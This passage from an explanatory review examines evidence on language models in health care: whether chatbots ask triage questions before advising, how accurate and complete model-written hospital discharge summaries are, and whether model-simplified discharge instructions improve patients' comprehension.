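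SymptomAI doesn't conflict with the Oxford trial, because it measured an earlier step. Its accuracy figure is most comparable to the share of Oxford conversations in which the chatbot named a relevant condition, which was 66% to 73%. The results are fairly close, although the scoring rules differ. Breda and colleagues did not test whether participants understood the list, picked the right diagnosis from it or sought the right level of care. All five groups used an AI agent, so the study also can't show whether any group did better than it would have with a search engine.

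Breda and colleagues attribute the poor results at Oxford largely to users who gave incomplete or misleading information. This explains only part of the problem, since about half of GPT-4o's loss came after the model had named a relevant condition. Better interviewing can draw out the missing information, but the user still has to choose among the suggestions. That choice may be harder with a list of five diagnoses than with the two or so that the Oxford chatbots typically offered.

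### Do current assistants ask before they advise?

SymptomAI's agents interviewed people because the researchers had told them to. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) tested what more recent models do without such an instruction. In July 2026, they presented four scripted patients to OpenAI's chat-latest, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. They chose these models to approximate the companies' consumer chatbots.

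Each script opened with a short, misspelled message and gave the warning signs later. One patient began with "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning", and later mentioned a "sugar problem", a skipped injection and strange breathing. Together these suggest diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening condition in which a lack of insulin makes the blood acidic. Another patient blamed a sore leg on a pulled muscle, but had a swollen calf after a long journey and took hormonal contraception, so a blood clot was possible.

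The researchers ran every script twice, once with no instruction and once with a short one. The instruction told the model to ask the questions most likely to change the assessment of urgency before giving advice, correct unsafe plans, recommend a suitable level of care and write a summary for a clinician.

| What the model did | No instruction | With instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Gave home-care advice before the patient had answered anything | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
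| Asked at least three questions about urgency in its first reply | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Corrected a dangerous plan once the patient stated it | 8 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Wrote a summary to give to a clinician | 0 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

Many first replies without the instruction contained both advice and questions. Early advice is sometimes safe, and a vomiting patient may need to know about fluids straight away, but a sick person may stop reading before reaching the questions. When Hua and colleagues typed the vomiting message into ChatGPT itself, running GPT-5.5, it first gave a page of advice on food and fluids and asked about major medical conditions only near the end.

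The wording of the opening message made a large difference. All three models responded to "chest hurt" with emergency warnings and questions, even without the instruction. They were much more likely to begin with home care when the patient had already suggested a harmless cause. The 74-year-old heart failure patient suggested one in her message about tight shoes and salt, and a model that accepted her explanation might never ask how she sleeps. Hua and colleagues also cite the ChatGPT Health study, in which recommendations for borderline cases changed much more often when friends or family played down the symptoms, usually towards less urgent care.

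The instruction did not ensure that the models asked the right questions. A scripted patient reveals the important facts at set points, so the researchers repeated the vomiting and leg cases with a simulated patient who disclosed medical facts only when asked. The long journey came up in all six leg conversations. In the vomiting case, the diabetes came up in one of three conversations without the instruction and in none of the three with it. Every model recognised the danger once the simulated patient mentioned the skipped insulin, so the models had the medical knowledge but had not asked for the fact they needed to apply it.

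In this small demonstration, Hua and colleagues wrote the cases, chose the expected behaviour and reviewed the transcripts themselves. They ran each combination only once and did not include doctors for comparison. They also included no cases with a harmless cause, so a model that sent everyone to hospital could have looked safe. They used a language model to simulate the patients, and the Oxford results are a reason to be cautious about such simulators. Still, a failure to ask about diabetes is easy to verify in a transcript, and it occurred in models nearly two years newer than those in the Oxford trial.

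*ELICITED* (2026) offers a possible explanation. It uses health records to build triage interviews in which the model plays the clinician and must draw out facts the patient could report. Most models asked similar high-priority questions early in the interview, but most of their questions were about the main complaint, the character of the symptoms, and pain. A model that asks several sensible questions about a patient's vomiting can still miss that the patient has diabetes.

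A worried person may abandon a chatbot that asks too many questions. *CARE-Bench* suggests that the best reply to a vague message may be a few targeted questions and a brief safety warning, rather than a long answer that mixes self-care advice, emergency signs and follow-up questions.

### Using a chatbot over weeks

The Oxford participants made one decision, but an illness can involve many decisions over weeks or months. *More than Decision Support* (Cao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) followed 25 patients with various conditions for four weeks. The patients kept diaries of how they used language models and then gave detailed interviews.

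Besides finding out what was wrong, patients used the models to weigh decisions about their care, sometimes in negotiation with their clinicians, and to prepare for conversations with those clinicians. They also used them to make sense of medical jargon after an appointment, and for company and emotional support. The same person's needs changed over time. For example, the study describes a patient with a perforated eardrum who used the model in different ways at different stages of care.

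Some of these uses might help even if the chatbot is no better than a search engine at identifying an illness. Someone who understands a prescription may take it correctly, and someone who can describe their symptoms clearly may get a better diagnosis from the doctor. Repeated use could also do harm, for example if a patient comes to trust the chatbot's mistaken explanation over the doctor's. Cao and colleagues found that patients felt more able to take part in their care, and that their relationships with clinicians changed as a result. But the study had no comparison group and did not measure whether patients' decisions or health improved. The researchers told participants at the start that the models could not replace professional care, and this warning may have made participants more careful than other users.

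Google has begun a randomised study of one of these uses. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), people with an upcoming appointment talk to an agent in the Google Health app. They can ask for help with their goals and questions, their relevant medical history or what to expect at the visit. The three groups use the same interface and differ only in the agent's instructions, so the study can show which instructions work best, but not whether patients do better when they prepare with an agent than without one.

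## How accurate and complete are hospital discharge summaries written by language models?

A discharge summary, unlike most chatbot answers, can be checked against the notes and results from the hospital stay. Doctors have often rated model-written summaries about equal to those written by other doctors, and the two newest comparisons favoured the model. But summaries with equal ratings can still differ greatly in their errors. In the studies that counted errors by type, the model's most common error was leaving something out.

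### From notes to draft

Dozens of people may write in a patient's record during one stay, so developers first have to choose which notes to give the model. For *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues (2026) first watched resident doctors write summaries at Imperial College Healthcare, a group of five London hospitals. The doctors relied on admission notes, ward round notes, specialist reviews, operation notes and test results. After a first round of testing, the team removed less useful material from the model's input, including some nursing notes.

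Epic, which makes health record software, has its own rules for its built-in drafting tool. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026) describe the version they tested at a Dutch hospital. It gave the model the patient's problem list, coded events and certain types of note in date order. The model received blood results, vital signs and scan findings only if someone had mentioned them in a note.

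Some omissions are unavoidable before the model starts writing. If only a nurse recorded the heart failure patient's ibuprofen, and the filter discards that note, no model can include the drug in the patient's summary. Other facts never enter the record. Carenzo and colleagues report that specialists' phone advice often goes unrecorded and that doctors rarely note when a task is finished. The model then has to infer which tasks are outstanding, and a wrong inference could lead the family doctor to pursue a test that the hospital has already done.

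The chosen notes must also fit the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. The Imperial team's version of GPT-4 had a window of 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the notes from some stays exceeded it. For these stays, a program cut the notes into five overlapping parts, GPT-4 deleted duplicated information from each part without rewording the rest, and the program joined the results. Deleting repeated information can also lose facts. For example, a drug that appears in two notes a week apart may have been stopped and restarted in between.

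The simplest way to get a summary is a single prompt containing all the notes and an instruction. Imperial used a template based on national guidelines for discharge summaries, along with four worked examples that its doctors had picked. Stanford's MedAgentBrief, which Grolleau and colleagues built, works in stages:

1. The model writes a first draft from the admission note and the last progress note.
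2. It goes through the remaining notes in date order, adds the important information from each, and tags every new statement with the note it came from.
3. It checks the draft for unsupported statements, and the tags become citations that a doctor can follow.

With GPT-4o, summaries written using the staged method included 65% of the facts that physicians considered essential, compared with 48% without it, but the method cost more and took longer.

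Models often introduce inaccuracies when writing the summary. The Stanford jury of models flagged a summary that said a patient had started the blood thinner apixaban, when doctors had switched the patient to it from another blood thinner, fondaparinux. The next doctor would not know about the earlier drug or ask why it was changed. Models also make errors with abbreviations, since "PT" can mean physiotherapy, prothrombin time (a clotting test) or simply patient. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial in a children's emergency department in which 58 model drafts contained 22 wrongly expanded abbreviations and 22 unsupported additions.

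Hallucinations tend to appear where a discharge summary normally has an entry but the notes have none. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4 not to include anything absent from the note, but it still added specialist appointments that nobody had arranged.

A doctor receives the draft by email in Stanford's pilot, and as editable text inside the patient's record in the Dutch hospital's current system. Any error the doctor misses becomes part of the patient's permanent record.

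### Two blinded comparisons

In July 2024, the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) study *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* analyzed summary narratives for 100 randomly selected hospital stays of three to six days between 2019 and 2022. For each stay, one narrative was by a physician and one by GPT-4 Turbo. Two hospital physicians separately checked each pair against all the notes from the stay. Family doctors and nursing-facility doctors, who receive such summaries, also rated the narratives' quality.

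| UCSF result, average per narrative | GPT-4 Turbo | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality (1 to 5) | 3.67 | 3.77 |
| Conciseness (1 to 5) | 4.01 | 3.70 |
| Comprehensiveness (1 to 5) | 3.72 | 4.13 |
| Errors | 2.91 | 1.82 |
| Overall potential for harm (0 to 7) | 0.84 | 0.36 |

The reviewers had no significant preference between the two, even though the model's narratives contained 60% more errors.

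Errors had nearly the same average harm score in both versions, 1.35 for the model's and 1.34 for the physicians'. The model's narratives had a higher overall harm score, probably because they contained more errors. The average overall score was below 1, the score for possible distress or inconvenience, for both the model's and the physicians' narratives. Six of the model's errors and five of the physicians' scored at least 4, meaning potential for permanent harm. Ten of those 11 errors were omissions.

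The sample excluded patients who moved between specialties and stays with more than 31,000 tokens of notes. The results may not apply to these cases, in which a doctor would most want help and a model has the most information to process.

Mehri and colleagues covered a wider range of patients, from 16 departments of the University Medical Centre in Groningen. GPT-4o, running in Epic's tool, wrote a second summary for each of 292 patients who left hospital during one week in April 2025. Two clinicians from a group of eight rated both versions blind. The median score for completeness was 4.5 out of 5 for the model and 5.0 for physicians, while the median for conciseness was 5.0 for the model and 4.5 for physicians. Both had a median of 5.0 for correctness and 14 out of 15 overall. The equal totals depend on giving completeness and conciseness the same weight, but a doctor taking over the patient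 might value completeness more.

The gap was clearer when reviewers were asked about trust. Both reviewers said they would trust 95.5% of the physicians' summaries for routine clinical use, and 85.3% of the model's. Both rejected nine of the model's summaries and none of the physicians'. Missing content may explain part of the gap, since 20 of the model's summaries scored 2 or less for completeness. Half of those lacked part of the clinical course, and nine lacked the management plan. Another possible reason, suggested by Mehri and colleagues, is that reviewers recognised the model's style and trusted its summaries less.

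The result for correctness is much weaker evidence because the reviewers did not have the patients' records. They could notice contradictions and medically implausible statements, but not believable false ones. Their finding of no hallucinations therefore means only that nothing looked invented. If the heart failure patient's summary had said 50 mg of spironolactone instead of 25 mg, they would have had little reason to object, because both are ordinary doses.

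### A pilot on a working ward

Stanford tested MedAgentBrief, which ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, on a 24-bed unit from August to October 2025. Doctors could use its drafts for their own patients. *JAMA Network Open* published the results in May 2026. According to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*, the system wrote 1,274 drafts, one per patient each night, for 384 patients who went home during the pilot. The 11 doctors used its text in 57% of the final summaries.

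They also gave feedback on 100 drafts, reporting omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in two. They judged that 88 had no potential for harm even if nobody edited them. Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* says that another 21 could cause mild harm, but the correct number must be 11, since the ratings would otherwise add up to 110.

One draft seemed likely to cause moderate harm. It mentioned the patient's switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics but omitted that the nine-day treatment was complete and that the tablets were meant to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. A reader could have mistaken the tablets for the rest of the treatment and stopped them too soon. Independent reviewers later decided that the draft posed no risk.

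Of the 100 drafts behind these error rates, 88 came from the 219 that physicians used and only 12 from the 165 they did not. If physicians rejected drafts because of errors, the rates across all drafts were higher. The pilot also had no physician-written summaries for comparison, so it cannot show whether 25% is better or worse than usual. Unlike the reviewers in the blinded studies, the pilot's reviewers were looking after the patients, so they could notice missing facts that an outsider would not.

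The doctors generally believed the drafts saved them more than ten minutes per summary, but the record system's logs showed a saving of three minutes at best, and some doctors took longer. Their average burnout score fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale of 0 to 4, but the pilot had few doctors and no control group, so the drafts may not be the reason. Stanford switched MedAgentBrief off in April 2026, before introducing a similar tool from its record supplier. The pilot's error rates may not apply to the replacement.

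### Nine test cases at Imperial, and larger studies since

Carenzo and colleagues used 52 stays from 2023, with an average length of 15 days. They developed their template on 43 of these and kept nine for the final test. The main question was whether a resident doctor would sign the summary:

| Would the doctor sign? | First version (43) | Second version (39) | Final test (9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 53% | 54% | 3 cases |
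| Yes, with minor changes | not offered | 28% | 5 cases |
| No | 47% | 18% | 1 case |

The drop in refusals from 47% to 18% may overstate the improvement, because doctors could answer only "yes" or "no" in the first round. The share of summaries they would sign without changes stayed almost the same. Readability improved considerably, so the second version was probably better, but the size of the improvement can't be determined from the table.

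In the final result, eight of nine summaries were acceptable, which is compatible with a true share of unacceptable summaries from 2% to 43%. Two of the nine had an inaccurate plan, and two had an incomplete one. The resident doctors who rated the summaries had also chosen the cases and helped write the prompt, and only one of them rated each summary. On the other hand, the anonymised notes had no dates, which made it harder for GPT-4 to put events in order than it would be in practice. Carenzo and colleagues conclude that the method is feasible but needs a larger test.

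A much larger London study appeared in November 2026. Yesil (2026), in *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial*, reports that clinicians at five sites checked 645 summaries by GPT-4o mini and 649 by clinicians against the full records. The probability that a reviewer would sign a summary with minor or no edits was 22.2 percentage points higher for the model's summaries. Reviewers gave 26.2% of the model's summaries a score of 3 or more for potential harm from missing or incorrect information, compared with 45.1% of the clinicians' summaries. For the section on plans and requested actions, the figures were 26.8% and 51.5%. The reviewers worked from old records and none of the summaries affected a patient's care, although the headline calls the study a trial.

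This is nearly the opposite of the UCSF result, and a better model probably doesn't explain the difference, because GPT-4o mini was small and cheap even when it was new. The clinicians' summaries differ more. At UCSF, reviewers gave physicians' narratives an average harm score of 0.36, while in London nearly half scored 3 or more. The scales may not match, but the London clinicians' summaries were probably worse. Doctors in their first two years after qualifying routinely write discharge summaries at Imperial, and if the same was true at the five sites, the model was compared with less experienced doctors than at UCSF.

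Newer models may also omit less. In a Stony Brook University study from October 2026, reported in Newsday (Spangler, 2026, *Study*), physicians compared summaries of 60 longer hospital stays written by GPT-5.2 and by doctors. They preferred GPT-5.2's summaries 95% of the time and found fewer clinically relevant omissions in them, but no significant difference in potential harm.

In the Swiss study *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes*, which used smaller models running inside the hospital, simpler cases consistently received better ratings. Long stays may be especially hard for models to summarise, but doctors find them hard too, especially if they met the patient near the end of the stay. As stays lengthen, a model's summaries could therefore get worse, but by less than the doctors' own.

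### Emergency department summaries

Summarizing an emergency visit is a smaller task than summarizing a hospital stay. Williams and colleagues had GPT-4 summarize a single note for each of 100 patients sent home from UCSF's emergency department. The notes had a median length of about 800 words. Two emergency medicine residents checked each summary. A third of GPT-4's summaries had no errors, compared with 10% of those by the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. Of GPT-4's summaries, 47% left out something relevant, 42% contained a hallucination and 10% an inaccuracy.

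Some of the hallucinations resulted from how the test was set up. UCSF had removed words from the notes to protect privacy, and in 15 cases GPT-4 filled a gap with a guess. One of these guesses was the most dangerous error in the study, a statement that a patient had vertigo, probably from a stroke, when the diagnosis was migraine. A hospital using complete notes would avoid these errors, but not the 11 invented specialist appointments or the seven invented warnings about when to return.

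*Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* (Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues, 2026) tested an even shorter text, the single sentence an emergency doctor uses to introduce a patient's history and complaint. GPT-4o first chose which notes to use from an earlier hospital stay. It always selected the heart tracing for shortness of breath and never for psychiatric assessments. Without examples, it wrongly presented events from the earlier stay as part of the current visit, so the researchers added three similar cases to the prompt as examples.

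Emergency physicians then rated 99 pairs blind. They scored the model higher than physicians for accuracy (4.18 vs. 3.40 out of 5) and completeness (3.69 vs. 3.25). They preferred the model's sentence in 50 cases and the physician's in 38, a difference that could be due to chance. The reviewers had only the notes available to the model, so a true detail the original doctor learned by meeting the patient could have looked like an error.

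*Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (2024) reported less favourable results. Reviewers rated the model's notes below the physicians' on every measure, including patient safety (4.06 compared with 4.50 out of 5).

### Why omissions outnumber inventions

Three sets of results separate the kinds of error:

| Summaries | Measure | Omissions | Inaccuracies | Hallucinations |
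|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCSF hospital stays, GPT-4 Turbo | Errors per summary | 1.75 | 0.93 | 0.23 |
| UCSF hospital stays, physicians | Errors per summary | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| UCSF emergency visits, GPT-4 | Summaries affected | 47% | 10% | 42% |
| Stanford pilot, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Summaries affected | 25% | 20% | 2% |

The percentages are not comparable with the counts, since one summary can contain several errors. The studies also define errors differently. Williams and colleagues called a false statement a hallucination only if the correct information was nowhere in the note, and otherwise an inaccuracy. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, one example of a hallucination is a summary that changed a patient's narrowed heart valve from "moderate" to "severe", which Williams and colleagues would have called an inaccuracy. Stanford's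 physicians counted some details as omissions when the draft mentioned them without enough emphasis. Reviewers in the Dutch study lowered the completeness score for anything missing instead of counting errors.

Omissions are the most common error in every row, largely because a model can invent something only in the sentences it writes but can omit any relevant fact from a whole stay. GPT-4o's Dutch summaries averaged 124 words and never exceeded 176, while the physicians' ranged from 40 to 966. The model hardly adjusted the length to the patient, so its summaries of complicated stays probably omitted the most. In the emergency study, GPT-4 condensed about 800 words into 235, so it had fewer facts to omit, which may be one reason omissions and hallucinations were almost equally common.

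Prompt instructions also make models more likely to omit information. In its prompt, Epic instructs the model to skip routine details and discourages it from making inferences that the notes don't support. This should reduce hallucinations, but a brief, cautious summary will also omit some facts that turn out to matter.

The balance between omissions and invented statements can shift with a different tool or prompt. *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries* (Subramanian and Rosner, 2025) discusses a New York study of residents editing drafts. The model's versions were more complete than the clinicians' but contained more invented statements. A developer who fixes omissions by asking for longer summaries should therefore count invented statements again.

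### Are physicians' own summaries a fair standard?

Models' summaries should be compared with the ones physicians write, since those are what patients get now, and they are often flawed. *Expert-Rated Documentary Quality of AI-Assisted Hospital Discharge Reports* cites more than 15 years of research showing that discharge reports are often incomplete or late, or lack a workable plan. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* adds that hurried clinicians copy old passages forward without editing them. At UCSF, physicians' narratives contained about as many hallucinations as the model's, so it would be unreasonable to reject the model for hallucinating at that rate.

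By the London reviewers' scores, about a quarter of the model's summaries still had substantial potential for harm. The clinicians' summaries scored worse on average, but that does not help a patient harmed by one of the model's. The Dutch comparison used a higher standard, because it included only patients with a finished physician's letter. Only 300 of the 1,065 people who left the hospital that week had one.

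Checking both versions against the notes can also be unfair to doctors, who may know things the notes leave out, as in the VeriFact study. Carenzo and colleagues cite research in which 39% of the information in discharge summaries came from outside the hospital record, including up to 11% from the doctor's memory. In three of their own nine test cases, the notes were insufficient and the reviewing doctor would have needed to ask the treating team.

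The same gap makes the model's summaries look more complete than they are. If the heart failure patient told her doctor that she could not manage a weekly trip for blood tests, and nobody wrote it down, a reviewer working from the notes would not count it as missing from the model's summary. A fairer test would have someone who treated the patient judge both versions. Stanford's reviewers had treated the patients but saw only the model's drafts, while those at UCSF and in Groningen compared both versions but had not treated the patients.

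## Can a model write discharge and visit instructions that patients can follow?

Patients with no medical training have to follow discharge instructions at home. Models can make the language much simpler, and several studies found that readers then understood more. No published trial appears to have measured whether patients given these simpler versions took their medicines correctly or returned to hospital less often.

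### What the patient needs to know

According to *Scoping Review of Adult Emergency Department Discharge Interventions*, clinicians and patients agree on the most important contents of emergency department instructions: the diagnosis, self-care, follow-up, and the signs that should bring the patient back. After a hospital stay, the patient also needs to know which medicines have changed, because the old packets are still in the cupboard, and whom to call with a question. For the 74-year-old patient with heart failure, the two discharge documents might read like this:

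| | Summary for her family doctor | Instructions for her |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines | Ibuprofen stopped, spironolactone 25 mg daily started | Stop taking ibuprofen. Take one spironolactone tablet each morning. |
| Follow-up | Repeat potassium in one week | Have a blood test at your doctor's surgery next Tuesday. |
| Warning signs | Often none | Weigh yourself every morning. Call us the same day if you gain two kilos in three days. |
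| Whom to call | Often none | The heart failure nurse, or an ambulance if you are struggling to breathe |

The model has to tell the patient what to do, as well as translate the jargon and leave out most of the hospital stay. Her record may lack facts she needs, such as a weight limit or the nurse's phone number, because the staff all know them. Adding a standard weight limit would help her, but a claim-by-claim check against her record would flag it as unsupported, just as it would flag an invented phone number. Evaluators therefore need to check the instructions against the hospital's approved advice as well.

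### What a readability score measures

Most studies report the Flesch-Kincaid grade, which estimates the US school grade a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

US guidance recommends writing patient materials at a sixth-grade level, about age 11 or 12. Suppose a doctor writes, "Discontinue ibuprofen, initiate one spironolactone tablet daily, and obtain repeat serum potassium measurement in one week." This sentence has 16 words and 39 syllables, so its grade is 0.39 × 16 + 11.8 × (39 ÷ 16) − 15.59, or 19.4, which is beyond a university degree.

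A plain version could be: "Stop taking ibuprofen. Take one spironolactone tablet each morning. Have a blood test in one week." It also has 16 words, but in three sentences and with 26 syllables. The table shows what happens to its score when a single detail changes:

| Version | Words | Sentences | Syllables | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's sentence | 16 | 1 | 39 | 19.4 |
| Plain version | 16 | 3 | 26 | 5.7 |
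| Plain version with "two spironolactone tablets" | 16 | 3 | 26 | 5.7 |
| Plain version with "one heart tablet" | 16 | 3 | 22 | 2.7 |

Doubling the dose in the instructions could raise the patient's potassium to a dangerous level, but it does not change the reading grade. Replacing the drug's name with "heart" lowers the reading grade by three, but she takes several heart tablets and would not know which one was meant. A developer who tunes a model for readability alone would reward that change.

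### Turning summaries into plain language

In *Generative Artificial Intelligence to Transform Inpatient Discharge Summaries to Patient-Friendly Language*, Zaretsky, Kim and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 rewrite 50 discharge summaries from NYU Langone Health in the summer of 2023. The average reading grade level fell from 11.0 to 6.2, and the average length from 1,520 words to 338. Scores on a standard checklist for understandability rose from 13% to 81%. The two physicians who filled in the checklist had also helped to write the prompt, but favouritism alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

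Two resident doctors then checked each rewrite against the original, giving 100 reviews. They rated the text completely correct in 54 reviews and raised a possible safety concern in 18. In one case GPT-4 wrote that chest pain had brought the patient to hospital, though the description of the hospital stay never mentioned any. In another it wrote that doctors "gave water pills for heart problems". The patient was only resuming their usual medicines but could have concluded that their heart had got worse. The two reviewers of each rewrite agreed on whether it deserved the top accuracy rating only 48% of the time.

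As in summaries written for clinicians, omissions were the most common fault. They accounted for 24 of the 46 reviews that found an inaccuracy, and hallucinations for four. Zaretsky and colleagues worried less about omissions because patients can also see the original summary, but that helps little if a patient needs the plain version because the original is too difficult.

The researchers also left out the part of the checklist that scores whether a reader can act on the text, because NYU's summaries don't tell patients what to do. That information is in separate discharge instructions, which the study didn't test.

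Later studies still found safety problems. *Validation of an AI-powered mobile application for personalizing medical note explanations* cites a study by Stanceski and colleagues that found safety concerns in 18% of AI-written discharge instructions. In *Evaluation of a large language model to simplify discharge summaries*, medical experts rated GPT-4o's simplified versions of 20 heart patients' summaries. They agreed the text was harmless in 83% of ratings when the model rewrote the whole summary at once, and in 88% when it rewrote each section separately. A July 2026 review, *An Evidence-Based Framework for Patient-Facing Artificial Intelligence Integration in the Emergency Department*, reports that newer models have reduced these risks.

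### Telling the model what to include

In *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Alqahtani, Al-Barakati and colleagues (2025) had a model write discharge instructions. They fine-tuned Mistral NeMo, a fairly small open model, by training it further on 28,673 discharge summaries from a Boston hospital, each paired with the instructions a physician had written for that patient.

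The researchers trained two versions. One always received a 21-word prompt that told it only to act as a doctor and write discharge instructions from the summary. The other received a 587-word prompt with guidance on structure, tone and safety. The researchers based this longer prompt on what the physicians' own instructions usually contained: the reason for admission, the main treatments, medicine changes with doses, follow-up, and warning signs.

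Two physicians rated the safety of the short-prompt and long-prompt texts for 40 patients. They judged 34 of the short-prompt texts unsafe, compared with two of the long-prompt texts. Only 16 of the long-prompt texts were safe as written, and the other 22 needed minor changes. With a sample of 40, the true unsafe rate for the long prompt could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to 17%.

The gap between the prompts reflects the short prompt's failure more than the long prompt's quality. The rating rules required explicit warning signs, which the short prompt did not mention. It also sometimes failed to produce instructions. For a patient with vertigo, it produced something like an admission note that falsely described the patient as having a language disorder and hallucinations. Only one physician rated each case, and blinding was probably ineffective because every short-prompt text contained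 formatting symbols that the long-prompt texts never used.

The researchers also report much higher word-overlap scores for the long prompt, but the figures are inconsistent. BLEU-4 rose by 20 points across all the test cases, yet by less than one point in each of the six hospital service groups that made up those cases.

Two of the long-prompt version's errors show how hard instructions are to check. In one, a physician had replaced a patient's atenolol with metoprolol and told the patient to stop the atenolol. Everything the model wrote about metoprolol was true, but it left out the instruction to stop the atenolol. Both drugs slow the heart, so a patient who still had atenolol at home and took both could collapse.

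In the vertigo case, the model wrote that doctors had started the patient on Valium. Alqahtani and colleagues count this as a hallucination because the physician's instructions don't mention the drug. But the model worked from the discharge summary, which may have mentioned it. Evaluators who check for hallucinations against a physician's instructions will sometimes mark true statements as invented, so the source record is a better reference.

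### Do readers understand more?

*DischargeSim* (2025) cites estimates that 40% to 80% of patients forget or misunderstand critical instructions soon after a hospital visit. It proposes an inexpensive test in which a model explains the discharge plan to simulated patients with different levels of literacy, who then answer questions about it. Tests with human readers are more informative, because simulated patients poorly predicted the results with real users in the Oxford trial.

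Three research groups have compared ordinary discharge documents with GPT-4's plain versions. Kumar, Wang and colleagues recruited patients at Duke University's health system (*A Cross-Sectional Study of GPT4-Based Plain Language Translation of Clinical Notes*, 2025). Holderried, Sonanini and colleagues used German actors trained to play patients (*Impact of GPT-4–Generated Discharge Letters on Patients' Medical Comprehension*, 2026). Bert, Rosset and colleagues tested Italian adults online and, separately, medical and nursing students (*Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter*, 2026).

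| Study | Readers | Measure | Original | GPT-4 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 553 patients | Average comprehension score, out of 4 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| Holderried and colleagues | 48 actors | Key points fully reported | 38.5% | 45.7% |
| Bert and colleagues, public | 341 adults | Median score, out of 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Bert and colleagues, students | 791 students | Median score, out of 6 | 3 | 4 |

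The Duke patients each read four summaries, two in the original wording and two rewritten in plain language by GPT-4, and answered multiple-choice questions about details such as the medicines and the reason for follow-up. They also finished the plain versions in about half the time. After adjustment for other factors, Black patients scored 0.63 points lower than White patients on the originals and 0.22 points lower on the plain versions. However, 2 Minute Medicine reports that only 553 of the 1,039 people who enrolled finished, and that those who dropped out were disproportionately Black or without a bachelor's degree. The result is therefore least certain for these groups, which seemed to gain most from the plain versions.

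Holderried and colleagues asked open questions, whose answers are harder to guess. Four physicians listed 72 points that a patient should take away from three letters, such as a changed dose or a symptom to watch for. The plain letters helped most with medicines, where the share of points that readers fully reported rose from 50.8% to 66.9%. They helped least with advice on lifestyle and managing the disease. Even with the plain letter in front of them, readers missed 24.3% of the points altogether.

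That comparison favors GPT-4. Its plain letters had omitted five of the 72 points, and the researchers excluded those points from the scores for both versions. A real patient would not learn them from the plain letter. If readers of the plain letters had scored zero on those five points, and readers of the originals had reported them as often as the rest, the plain letters' advantage would have shrunk from about seven percentage points to four.

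The Italian result is a second reason to distrust readability formulas. GPT-4's letters scored almost the same as the originals on the Gulpease index, a readability formula for Italian, yet readers understood them considerably better. The prompt had also asked for clearer organisation and explicit explanations, which such formulas don't measure. Readers were no better at finding the date of the follow-up appointment, perhaps because a date is no easier to find in plain prose. The study was not properly randomised, since the letter each person received depended on whether their age was odd or even, but that rule is unlikely to have produced such a large difference in comprehension by itself.

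All three groups collected their data in 2023 or 2024. None of the readers received a letter about their own illness. A patient reading about their own heart has more reason to concentrate, but may also be frightened, tired or in pain.

NYU Langone Health has run a randomised trial with its own inpatients. The registry entry, *Using Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Create Patient-Friendly Discharge Summaries*, lists 61 participants and an end date of May 2025, but no results appear to have been published. Even a positive result could hardly settle whether plain instructions prevent readmissions, because that would take hundreds or thousands of patients. In Dresden, Hasani, Richter and colleagues (2025) plan two randomised trials in neurosurgery, described in *Layperson-Friendly AI Translation of Medical Documents to Improve Doctor–Patient Communication*. Patients will receive a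 medically checked plain version of their documents before a consultation, and the main outcome is the quality of the conversation with the doctor.

There is even less evidence on translation into other languages. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* used four sets of instructions, each 65 to 109 words long, which an emergency physician wrote for the test. Even a perfect result on such short texts would be weak evidence that the tools can translate a three-page letter with ten medicines.

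### From a conversation to a note

A model can also write instructions based on the conversation between doctor and patient. An ambient scribe is a tool that records a visit and drafts the clinical note. Speech recognition turns the recording into a transcript. A language model then picks out the medically relevant information and sorts it into sections, typically the patient's account, the examination, the test results, and the assessment and plan. The clinician edits and signs the draft. A model can also use the transcript to write a visit summary for the patient.

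*Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* contrasts this with dictation, in which the clinician decides every word. Because a scribe interprets the conversation, it can leave things out, invent them or attribute them to the wrong person. If the heart failure patient says that her sister takes warfarin, a blood thinner, the scribe could put it on the patient's own medicine list. Unlike the hospital record, a recording keeps what the patient says even if nobody writes it down, but it will miss a swollen ankle that the doctor sees but doesn't mention aloud.

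Developers have tested the writing step mainly on two public collections from 2023. MTS-Dialog has about 1,700 short conversations, each paired with one section of a note. ACI-Bench has 207 role-played visits with complete notes. Annotators wrote the MTS-Dialog conversations from existing notes, so the conversations contain what the notes need and are easier to write notes from than real ones. Neither collection can show how well a tool works when a child is crying or someone mumbles a dose.

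### Trials of ambient scribes

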